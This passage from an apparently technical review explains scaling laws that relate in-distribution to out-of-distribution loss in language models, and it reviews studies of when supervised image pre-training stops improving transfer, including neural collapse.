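The formula assumes that κ is the same whether a developer adds parameters or data. If this assumption fails, one curve can't fit every model. In Yao and colleagues' forecasting experiments, OOD loss kept pace with ID loss as networks grew, but not as the pre-training data grew. Two such networks could therefore have the same ID loss but different OOD loss if one reached that ID loss with more parameters and the other with more data.

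### Why the OOD floor can stay high

E_OOD is the loss that the best possible model of the source data would have on the target data, so it depends on both datasets. It can be well above the loss that training on the target data would reach.

Suppose that a phrase is always followed by one of two words. The two are equally common in the source text, but in the target text the first word follows 90% of the time. A perfect model of the source gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss on the target text is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a perfect model of the target, which gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Training on more source text only brings a model's predictions closer to the source frequencies, which are wrong for the target. The difference of 0.37 would disappear only if the surrounding text indicated which kind of document it came from, and the source contained enough documents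 of that kind to learn from.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated such floors for HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They measured the loss on the words of the correct answer. The fitted floor was 2.08 to 2.12 for models pre-trained on four collections made largely of web text, 2.39 for those pre-trained on mathematical and scientific text, and 2.48 for those pre-trained on code. Their fitted constants imply that a model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on educational web pages with the most compute they used, would have a HellaSwag loss of about 2.33, which is lower than that of an infinitely large model trained on unlimited code.

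Unlike the transfer gap that Mikami and colleagues fitted, this floor applies to models used without any further training on target data.

### 528 language models on six corpora

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. FineWeb is filtered web text, and FineWeb-Edu is a subset of it selected for educational content. SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus are broader mixtures, ProofPile 2 is mainly mathematical and scientific, and StarCoder is code. Because the floors came from separate scaling fits, each curve had only two numbers to fit, K and κ. To test the curves, they then trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using about 20 times as much compute as the largest run in the fits. Most of the curves predicted the large models' losses well.

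When the target was held-out text from another of the six corpora, many curves were close to straight lines. The clearest exceptions were from English web text to code. In these curves, which have κ above 1, lower loss on English at first came with much lower loss on code, but later improvements on English came with smaller and smaller improvements on code.

The curves for question-answering tasks often bent the other way. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, κ was 0.36 on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and 0.53 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU (a broad exam-style test), but 1.08 on HellaSwag. According to the ARC-Easy fit, reducing the FineWeb-Edu loss from 2.97 to 2.47 lowers the loss on the correct answers by 1.03, and a further reduction half as large, to 2.22, lowers it by 0.81. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that material useful for these questions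 is rare in the pre-training text, so only larger models or models late in training learn it.

### How accurate the predictions are

The same kind of law also relates the losses of models trained on different corpora, if the models match in size and number of training tokens. Between the ID losses of such pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. Changing the corpus therefore affected how high the excess loss was more than how fast it fell.

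This is useful to a developer who has already trained many models on one corpus and is considering another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained eight small models on the new corpus and used the law to translate the full scaling curve from the old corpus to the new one. The translated curve explained about 99% of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the new corpus, nearly as much as a curve fitted to all 88. A curve fitted to the eight small models alone explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the corpus.

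Predicting the target-task loss of a large model was harder. In the next test, the developer has trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and wants to predict the target-task loss of a model of the same size trained on another corpus, again with only eight small runs on the new corpus. The table gives the average error over five new corpora, as a percentage of the true loss.

| Basis of the prediction | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU humanities | MMLU science and mathematics |
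|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-to-loss law, from the FineWeb-Edu model's ID loss | 1.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Loss-to-loss law, from the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on the same task | 1.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 6.4% |
| Trend with computing power in the eight runs | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Joint scaling law fitted to the eight runs | 2.1% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Assuming the same loss as the FineWeb-Edu model | 9.2% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.5% |

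The law gave the best prediction on three of the four tasks, but it was often only a little better than a simple trend with computing power, and the trend was slightly better on the science and mathematics questions. The 23.1% error arose when one noisy task loss was used to predict another. ID loss is a less noisy predictor because it averages over far more text.

### Two readings of κ

Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that κ below 1 means increasing returns, while Li and colleagues, in their ECG study, say it means diminishing returns. Both are right because the two papers measure returns differently.

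Take K = 1 and κ = 0.5, so that the OOD excess loss is the square root of the ID excess loss.

| ID excess loss | OOD excess loss | OOD loss removed since the previous row, per unit of ID loss removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.40 | |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

Cutting the ID excess from 0.04 to 0.01 halves the OOD excess from 0.2 to 0.1. Cutting the last 0.01 lowers the OOD excess by another 0.1, as much as the previous 0.03 did. The same reduction in ID loss therefore lowers OOD loss by more as ID loss approaches its floor, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call increasing returns.

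In the same example, cutting the ID excess by three quarters cuts the OOD excess by only half. For small changes, a 1% cut in ID excess gives a κ% cut in OOD excess, here 0.5%. Li and colleagues refer to this smaller proportional improvement as diminishing returns.

The proportional reading is the relevant one for planning a larger model, because multiplying the parameter count by a fixed factor also multiplies the ID excess by a fixed factor. With an ID exponent of 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the OOD exponent is 0.15, so halving the ID excess takes about ten times the parameters and halving the OOD excess takes about a hundred times. The per-unit reading is more useful for comparing two trained models. When κ is well below 1, a seemingly negligible difference of 0.01 in ID loss may go with a large difference on the target task.

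A low κ can also result from ID loss falling quickly, rather than from poor transfer. Suppose two pre-training methods both have an OOD exponent of 0.1, but their ID exponents are 0.2 and 0.8. Their OOD excess losses shrink equally fast as the models grow, but their values of κ are 0.5 and 0.125. Li and colleagues measured a higher κ after self-supervised than after supervised pre-training, but that alone does not show which method reaches the lower OOD loss.

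### What moves the curve

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe, so they could not tell which choices the curves depended on. *LLMs on the Line* tested this with over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). It changed one aspect of training at a time and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. A change that only makes training more efficient moves a model further along the same curve, while one that affects transfer puts it on a different curve.

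The study measured the area between the curves fitted before and after each change. It measured loss in bits per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Changing the pre-training data gave an area of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for the tokenizer and 0.02 each for the architecture, model size, context length and optimizer settings.

The architectures were quite different. Llama is a Transformer, in which each position can access earlier tokens directly, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward. The next table compares models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens. C4 is a collection of web pages, and the Pile models were trained only on the uncopyrighted parts of the Pile.

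| Pre-training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
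| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |

The Llama models trained on the Pile and on C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but the C4 model is better by 0.31 on HellaSwag and worse by 0.87 on MMLU. The better corpus depends on the target task, so no single measure of quality can rank the two corpora for every task.

Architecture sometimes matters, however. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same ID loss, but their losses on ARC-Easy differ by 0.46, almost as much as those of the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4. The claim that architecture hardly matters holds better for averages over many tasks than for individual tasks.

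The tokenizer's role is also less settled than the small area suggests. An earlier workshop version of *LLMs on the Line* listed both the data and the tokenizer as decisive factors, but the final version lists only the data. Some publicly released models also did not fall on the curves of the study's own models. The paper suggests this may be because the released models share weights between their first and last layers.

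### Evidence from single tokens

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found a related pattern across small batches of text. They trained language models on web text from FineWeb with six optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight updates, and split the validation text into thousands of batches. After 10,000 steps, the loss was about 0.07 lower with Muon, a recent optimizer, than with the widely used Adam, and the difference was almost the same on every batch. Moderate changes in architecture also shifted the losses nearly evenly. But training on scientific papers or code instead of web text changed which batches were easy and which were hard.

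If a new optimizer lowered the loss by the same amount on every token, it would lower ID and OOD loss equally, and the developer could predict transfer without considering the optimizer. But the pattern was weaker on data further from the training data, where OOD loss is also harder to predict. It was strong on C4, weaker on scientific papers and code, and absent on random sequences of tokens. It also did not hold between the standard model and one a twelfth as wide.

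Some changes to the data don't shift the curve either. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of 14 to 600 million parameters trained either on repeated passes over the same text or on paraphrases of it. On each target task, all the runs fell on one curve. Perhaps changing the data has little effect unless it brings in different content, not just more versions of the same content.

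### Optimizers that do change transfer

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimizer designed to move models off the usual curve relating in-distribution loss to out-of-distribution loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over many sources of pre-training text, so the final weights may be far from the best weights for any one source. The optimizer instead favours weights at which the updates from different sources point in similar directions. The idea is that such weights will also be close to good ones for a source the model has never seen.

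For a model with 3 billion parameters, pre-training loss was nearly the same with Nexus (1.602) as with AdamW (1.606), a standard variant of Adam. Nexus lowered OOD loss on a separate private text collection from 1.302 to 1.290, and average loss over eight target tasks from 1.633 to 1.601. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44% to 59%, and average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Muon raised average accuracy by only 2.3 points, even though it lowered pre-training loss by 0.029.

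The shift in loss is much smaller than the differences between corpora in *LLMs on the Line*, so it does not overturn the finding that data matters most. But it does show that the finding covers only the optimizer settings the study tried. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives another reason for caution, for fine-tuned models. It reports that the value of weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, with the lowest pre-training loss did not always give the best accuracy after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Such an effect would not appear in *LLMs on the Line*, which tested its models without fine-tuning.

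### Accuracy on the line

The idea of looking for a single curve comes partly from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar test images with its accuracy on unfamiliar images of the same classes. As in Naganuma and colleagues' study, "in-distribution" here means the labelled images used for the final training.

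They plotted both accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%, so that 50% is as far from 84% as 84% is from 98%. The points then fell close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the line explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on several newly collected test sets. Changing the model size, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks.

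As with language models, pre-training on different data sometimes changed the line relating ID to OOD performance. Models pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images. But on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, they followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

On one medical dataset, for detecting tumours in tissue images, there was no useful linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. The OOD images came from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues note that the hospitals stained and scanned their samples differently. Pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and heavily augmenting the training images reduced the spread in OOD accuracy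 but did not eliminate it.

The language-model law extends this work to loss and to curved relations. Unlike the straight-line relations for images, it depends on estimates of the loss floors.

### Where the predictions are weakest

The ARC-Easy fit shows how uncertain the OOD floor can be. Its estimated floor is 0.07, which would mean that an unlimited model trained on educational web pages gives the words of the correct answers an average probability of about 93%. But by the same fit, even the 3.3-billion-parameter model would have an ARC-Easy loss of about 2.9. A curve with a floor of 1.0 and κ = 0.49 would stay within 0.05 of the published one for FineWeb-Edu losses between 2.97 and 2.22. Measurements with errors of several per cent cannot distinguish the two curves, even though they have very different values of κ and predict very different losses for a much larger model. Brandfonbrener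 and colleagues suspect that bad floor estimates cause many of their failed predictions.

The law also fits less well at high loss, which mostly means early in training. *LLMs on the Line* found this on some datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also saw more scatter at high loss, but could not tell whether it was noise or a sign that the power law does not hold over the whole range. Small models have high loss, so a developer who fits the law only to small models is using the part of the curve where it is least reliable.

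Predicting accuracy from loss is another difficulty. On a hard multiple-choice task, small models' accuracy stays at chance even as their loss on the correct answer falls. *LLMs on the Line* reports that Mamba models never beat guessing on the harder ARC questions, although their loss followed the law. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which this loss doesn't measure. Still, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models with the same target-task loss had roughly the same error rate, whichever corpus they had trained on, so target-task loss is a better guide to accuracy than ID loss.

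They tested only 11 tasks, all multiple-choice, and wider surveys find prediction less reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites an estimate that as few as 39% of target tasks scale reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds that changing the validation data, the task or the experimental setup can change the form of the relation, so a curve fitted in one setting may not apply in another. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports settings where pre-training loss does not predict results on the target task. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of brain recordings, accuracy sometimes fell while pre-training loss was still improving.

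## Where supervised image pre-training stopped improving transfer

The curves for language models relate two losses after self-supervised pre-training. Image researchers have similarly asked whether networks pre-trained on human labels do better on other tasks when they classify their pre-training images better. An early study found that they do, almost without exception. A much larger study found that performance on other tasks usually levels off as pre-training accuracy rises.

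### A straight line from ImageNet

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet and tested them on 12 other classification datasets, including food, birds, cars, textures and scenes. They plotted accuracy on a logit scale, which, like the probit scale, spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99 with linear probes and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

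This correlation held only for networks with the same training recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues probed publicly released networks, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed probe accuracy on the other datasets about as much as replacing the worst network with the best. The choices mattered much less after fine-tuning.

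The 16 networks also covered a narrow range of ImageNet accuracy, from 71.6% to 80.8%, over which a curved relationship can easily look linear.

### 4,800 networks and a flattening curve

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, covered a wider range by collecting more than 4,800 supervised training runs that other researchers had done for their own purposes. The networks had ten million to ten billion parameters. They included 2,974 Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens, and 1,593 MLP-Mixers, which combine information across patches with simpler layers. The other 249 were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Each network had learned to classify images from either JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million images in 18,000 classes, or ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,000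 classes.

Abnar and colleagues compared each network's accuracy on its pre-training task with its accuracy on more than 20 target tasks. These ranged from recognising pets to classifying satellite images and counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Most of the tests were few-shot linear probes, trained on 1 to 25 labelled images per class.

On most tasks, target accuracy rose with pre-training accuracy at first and then levelled off well below 100%. On several it had stopped rising within the range they studied. The best network for one task was often far from the best for another. To describe the trend, Abnar and colleagues fitted

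e_DS = k·(e_US)^α + e_IR

- e_US is the "upstream" error, the share of held-out pre-training images that the network gets wrong.
- e_DS is the "downstream" error, the share of target images it gets wrong.
- k and α set the height and shape of the curve.
- e_IR, the "irreducible" error, is the target error predicted for a network that makes no errors on the pre-training task.

Under the formula, target accuracy cannot exceed 1 − e_IR. The formula has the same form as the shifted power law for language models, but with error rates in place of losses and a pre-training floor of zero. Its α corresponds to the transfer exponent κ, not the model-size exponent.

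The table shows an invented example with k = 0.6, α = 4 and e_IR = 0.10.

| Pre-training accuracy | Target accuracy | Gain since the previous row (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.6% | |
| 20% | 65.4% | 14.8 |
| 30% | 75.6% | 10.2 |
| 40% | 82.2% | 6.6 |
| 50% | 86.3% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| 100% | 90.0% | 1.5 |

Raising pre-training accuracy from 10% to 50% adds about 36 points on the target task, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds less than four.

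Target accuracy flattens early because α is well above 1. If α were 1, target accuracy would rise at a constant rate all the way to 90%. With α = 4, halving the pre-training error removes 94% of the target error above e_IR, so almost all of a moderately good network's remaining target error is e_IR, which better pre-training accuracy cannot reduce.

### Fitting the best networks

Networks with the same pre-training accuracy often differed widely in accuracy on a target task. A curve through the middle of this scatter would depend on which training recipes researchers tried most often. Abnar and colleagues therefore preferred to fit the curve to the upper edge of the convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around all the points.

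Every point on this edge is achievable, even where no single network lies, by choosing at random between networks. For example, if one network has 30% pre-training accuracy and 70% target accuracy, and another has 50% and 80%, picking one of the two with equal probability for each image gives 40% and 75% on average. The edge therefore shows the best target accuracy available at each level of pre-training accuracy, given the networks in the collection.

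To check the formula, Abnar and colleagues fitted it to results with pre-training accuracy below 45% and used it to predict results between 45% and 50%. The predictions were close, even when the formula was fitted to a sample of 500 networks. The error was about ten times smaller when they fitted the formula to the convex hull than when they fitted it to all the points.

### What the irreducible error contains

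A target dataset may contain wrong or ambiguous labels, which no network could predict reliably. Abnar and colleagues argue that e_IR must include more than this noise, because the noise in a target dataset is fixed, while the fitted e_IR changed with the pre-training dataset and with the number of labelled target images. If e_IR measured only label noise, the flattening would not be evidence about transfer.

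The change in e_IR between pre-training datasets is better evidence that features matter than its change with the number of labelled images. The second change could occur even if the features were ideal, because a probe trained on one image per class will make mistakes that a probe trained on 25 would not. Part of e_IR therefore comes from having too few target labels, which a user can fix by labelling more images.

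The estimates of e_IR are also noisy. Abnar and colleagues correlated e_IR with the number of labelled images for eight target tasks and two pre-training datasets. The correlation was negative in 14 of the 16 cases, as expected. But for pet breeds after pre-training on ImageNet-21k it was +0.94, meaning that the predicted limit got worse with more labels, which is hard to explain except as an error in the fit.

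### Model size, data and training time

Plotting target accuracy against the amount of pre-training data can be misleading. In *MLP-Mixer* (2021), few-shot ImageNet accuracy levelled off for a large ResNet as it was pre-trained on more of JFT, but kept rising for a large Mixer. The ResNet may have stopped learning from JFT, or it may have kept learning things that no longer helped on ImageNet. Plotting ImageNet accuracy against pre-training accuracy distinguishes the two explanations.

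Abnar and colleagues made such plots for a set of controlled runs. They trained Vision Transformers with the same basic recipe, varying only the model size (9 million to 324 million parameters), the share of JFT used (2% to 100%) and the number of passes over the data (7, 14 or 21). On each target task, all the runs fell close to one curve, and increasing any of the three factors moved a network along it. Model size had the largest effect. Abnar and colleagues conclude that the three factors affect target accuracy only through pre-training accuracy.

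They scored how well the curve predicted target accuracy, with 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for always guessing the average. The score was below 0.26 on 22 of 25 tasks and between 0.40 and 0.45 on the other three, which were finding tumours in lymph-node scans, grading diabetic eye disease and judging the distance to a vehicle. The claim that scale acts only through pre-training accuracy is therefore weaker for these three tasks.

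Transfer also flattened in the controlled runs, so the mixture of recipes in the larger collection was not the only cause. Recipes still mattered, because when ImageNet was the target, the controlled runs formed a nearly straight line through the middle of the scatter, well below the best networks. Someone who scaled up only this recipe would have seen steady progress and could have missed that other recipes did better at the same pre-training accuracy.

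Abnar and colleagues also fine-tuned the controlled networks on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. They found the same general pattern, so frozen features are not the only cause of saturation. These target datasets were small, however, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### Earlier layers that transfer better

Abnar and colleagues investigated why some tasks saturate sooner than others by training few-shot classifiers on features from different layers of a network pre-trained on JFT. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, while later layers tend to respond to features more specific to the pre-training classes.

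For ImageNet, which resembles JFT, each later layer gave better accuracy. The last layer was not the best for two tasks that saturated early, classifying land use from aerial photographs and classifying tissue textures in images of colorectal cancer. On the tissue images, features from the fifth or sixth layer worked better than those just before the output. Removing the later layers could give the same accuracy or better with a smaller network.

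Abnar and colleagues conclude that target accuracy saturates when the pre-trained network lacks the fine-grained features the task needs. In support, they point out that on each task, the curve of target accuracy against layer depth looked much like the curve against pre-training accuracy. This similarity fits the idea that larger and better-trained networks mainly improve features specific to the pre-training labels, but does not prove it. Changing the labels while keeping the images fixed would test this more directly.

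### Changing the last layer

Transferring a classifier to a new task means discarding its last layer, often called the head, along with whatever that layer has learned. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that stronger weight decay on the head during pre-training reduced pre-training accuracy but improved few-shot transfer.

Abnar and colleagues increased weight decay in the head while keeping it fixed in the rest of the network. Pre-training accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, but accuracy on many target tasks kept rising beyond that peak, so the best setting for transfer often gave poor pre-training accuracy. The effect was largest when the probe was trained on only one labelled image per class. Making the head learn more slowly than the rest of the network had a similar effect.

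Their explanation is that a restricted head forces the layers below it, which are the ones a user keeps, to do more to separate the classes. They measured this with the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. With stronger weight decay on the head, the margin shrank at the output but grew in the layer just below, and the weights of the layers below the head became larger.

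This helps only if the target task needs similar information to the pre-training task. Abnar and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on 1,000 images per task and compared them, choosing extreme settings to make the differences clear. The table gives some of the accuracies.

| Target task | No weight decay on the head | Strong weight decay on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 51% | 79% |
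| Scenes, such as cathedrals and rivers | 42% | 65% |
| Land use from satellite images | 94% | 95% |
| Tumours in lymph-node scans | 78% | 77% |
| House numbers | 72% | 60% |
| Distance to the nearest object | 65% | 49% |
| Number of objects in a scene | 72% | 42% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 69% | 68% |

The averages are almost equal, but the two networks' accuracy differs by up to 30 points on a single task. No setting suited every task. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports using a weight decay of 3.0 on the head and 0.03 elsewhere to improve few-shot results. Given Abnar and colleagues' table, such a choice probably favours recognising objects and scenes over counting objects or judging distances.

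*Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) later found a related loss of spatial information in small Vision Transformers. The networks first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and some were then trained further on class labels. This extra training destroyed spatial structure in their features and cancelled the benefit of the earlier pre-training for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

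### How far the law can be trusted

Abnar and colleagues tested their formula up to 50% pre-training accuracy and successfully predicted results over a range of five percentage points. But e_IR describes a network with 100% pre-training accuracy, so estimating it requires extrapolating another fifty points.

Curves with very different limits can fit the same data points, as with the loss floors fitted to language models. A second invented curve, with k = 0.6, α = 3 and e_IR = 0.05, has a limit of 95% instead of the earlier example's 90%, but the two curves stay within 1.4 percentage points of each other at every pre-training accuracy from 10% to 50%.

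Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, found the same problem in real data. They pre-trained a Vision Transformer on JFT and fitted its few-shot ImageNet error with power laws that level off at a floor, using results from up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but the curve with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error at one to two billion examples. That steeper curve has a higher floor, so the best fit overestimated how much further training would help.

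The form of the curve is also uncertain. Abnar and colleagues' formula can only approach a single limit, so if the data end in a flat stretch, the fitted curve stays flat. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that can bend several times and has a separate limit for each input, such as model size or data. A flat stretch may then mean only that one input is too small. They report that this formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler ones on both pre-training and target tasks, but it has many more constants to estimate.

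Perfect pre-training accuracy may also be impossible. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* describes the labels in a larger version of JFT as semi-automatic, and some are bound to be wrong or ambiguous. Abnar and colleagues acknowledge that target accuracy reaches its limit at the lowest achievable pre-training error, which they set to zero for simplicity. In the first invented example, a lowest error of 40% would limit target accuracy to 88.5% instead of 90%.

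Because the formula uses accuracy, it does not directly describe OOD loss. Loss can keep falling after accuracy has stalled, for example when a network becomes more confident in answers that were already right. Yang and colleagues measured both after fine-tuning small, supervised Vision Transformers. On three of their four target datasets, the exponents on pre-training data were nearly the same for error and loss. On CIFAR-10, the exponent was 0.67 for loss and 10.1 for error, which is so large that it probably reflects a bad fit. All four targets were ordinary photographs, and the classes of one were a subset of the pre-training classes. The results confirm diminishing returns on familiar kinds of image, but Yang and colleagues did not test tasks like tissue classification, where Abnar and colleagues saw the earliest saturation.

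The way Abnar and colleagues gathered their networks may also exaggerate saturation on unusual tasks. They note that researchers usually tune networks for a specific target, most often ImageNet. Networks tuned for tissue images might have raised the upper edge of the scatter for that task. The controlled runs do not rule this out, because they varied scale but little else in the recipe.

Abnar and colleagues studied only supervised pre-training, so they could not tell whether labels caused the saturation. *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (2021) suggests that labels may play a part. A network trained on ImageNet labels had 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and one trained with the self-supervised method MoCo-v2 had 67.7% when probed. On nine datasets with finely divided classes, the self-supervised network did better, with 69.7% against 65.2%. After full fine-tuning,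 the difference shrank to 0.4 points. The comparison used only one network per method, so it can't show how either method scales, and the self-supervised network trained for more than twice as many passes over the data.

### Later tests on practical tasks

A flat curve is easier to interpret if better results on the target task are known to be possible. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 architectures pre-trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned them on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical use. They tuned the training settings separately for each architecture. Four of the datasets came from public competitions, which showed how well specialised methods could do.

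The table gives the slope among networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. A slope of 0.1 means that ten more points on ImageNet go with one more point on the target task.

| Target task | Slope |
|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

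The two lowest slopes have different causes. On the satellite images, every network above 60% ImageNet accuracy already scored over 98.5%, so there was hardly any room to improve. On diabetic eye disease there was room, and Fang and colleagues raised the score by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, by using larger images, more varied training images and extra data. A better ImageNet architecture did not help, since a ResNet with 152 layers scored 0.890 with these changes and one with 50 layers scored 0.896. The winning competition entry scored 0.936.

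This is stronger evidence of failed transfer than a fitted e_IR, because it needs no extrapolation. It also shows that saturation can persist despite careful fine-tuning. But the networks differed in architecture and all used ImageNet, so the results do not show how more labelled images would affect transfer.

Fang and colleagues also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with their own training setup and found a strong correlation, so the disagreement between the two studies seems to come from the target tasks. All 12 of the earlier datasets consisted of web images, as ImageNet does, while the six practical ones did not. However, visual similarity to ImageNet does not reliably predict the slope. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like web photographs but had the largest slope, while photographs of cassava leaves had a slope near zero.

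*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 newer networks on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and recognising individual whales. The networks included supervised and self-supervised ones, and some trained on images with captions. Stevens trained linear probes and found that ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average ecology scores. Two networks with 86.7% ImageNet accuracy had average ecology scores of 41.7 and 36.9.

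The rank correlation was 0.55 for all the networks and 0.42 for those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens reads this as a sign that ImageNet stops being informative for the best networks. The evidence for a drop is weak because the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.45 to 0.64 and 0.15 to 0.65). Correlations also usually fall when the networks being compared are more alike. Many of the networks were also not pre-trained on ImageNet. *BioBench* therefore supports the advice to test on the task itself, but does not directly confirm that supervised pre-training saturates.

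## Why training on labels can limit what transfers

Abnar and colleagues concluded that image classifiers stop improving on a target task when their features lack the fine detail the task needs. The training loss may be one reason the detail is missing. Cross-entropy trains a network to separate huskies from tractors, but not one husky from another. The network may therefore discard features that distinguish individual dogs, and then do badly at recognising them.

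Removing such detail can even lower the loss. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, and its predictions can be most confident when all huskies have nearly the same features.

### Neural collapse and class separation

Neural collapse is the extreme result of this pressure. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies its training images correctly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four properties:

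- Images of one class all have nearly the same features, close to the average for that class.
- The class averages are equally far from one another, and as far apart as possible.
- The last layer's weights for a class point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest.

Most networks collapse only partly. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, therefore measured class separation on a scale from 0 to 1:

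R² = 1 − d_within/d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between the features of two images from the same class, and d_total is the average distance between the features of any two images. Distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. If d_within is 0.2 and d_total is 0.8, R² is 0.75. If the features collapse fully within each class, d_within is 0 and R² is 1.

### Higher ImageNet accuracy, worse features

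Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks per loss. They then trained linear probes on eight other image datasets and fine-tuned the networks on the same datasets. The table shows five of the losses.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food, probe | Cars, probe | Pets, probe | Average of eight datasets, fine-tuned |
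|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | 77.7% | 0.57 | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, and cosine softmax uses the direction of the feature vector but not its length. Plain cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of all nine losses but the best probe results on most datasets. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across the nine losses.

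The losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that class separation hurts transfer. A better test is to keep the cosine softmax and change only its temperature. At a higher temperature, the features have to line up more closely with the class weights to give the same confidence. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on cars fell from 45% to 26%.

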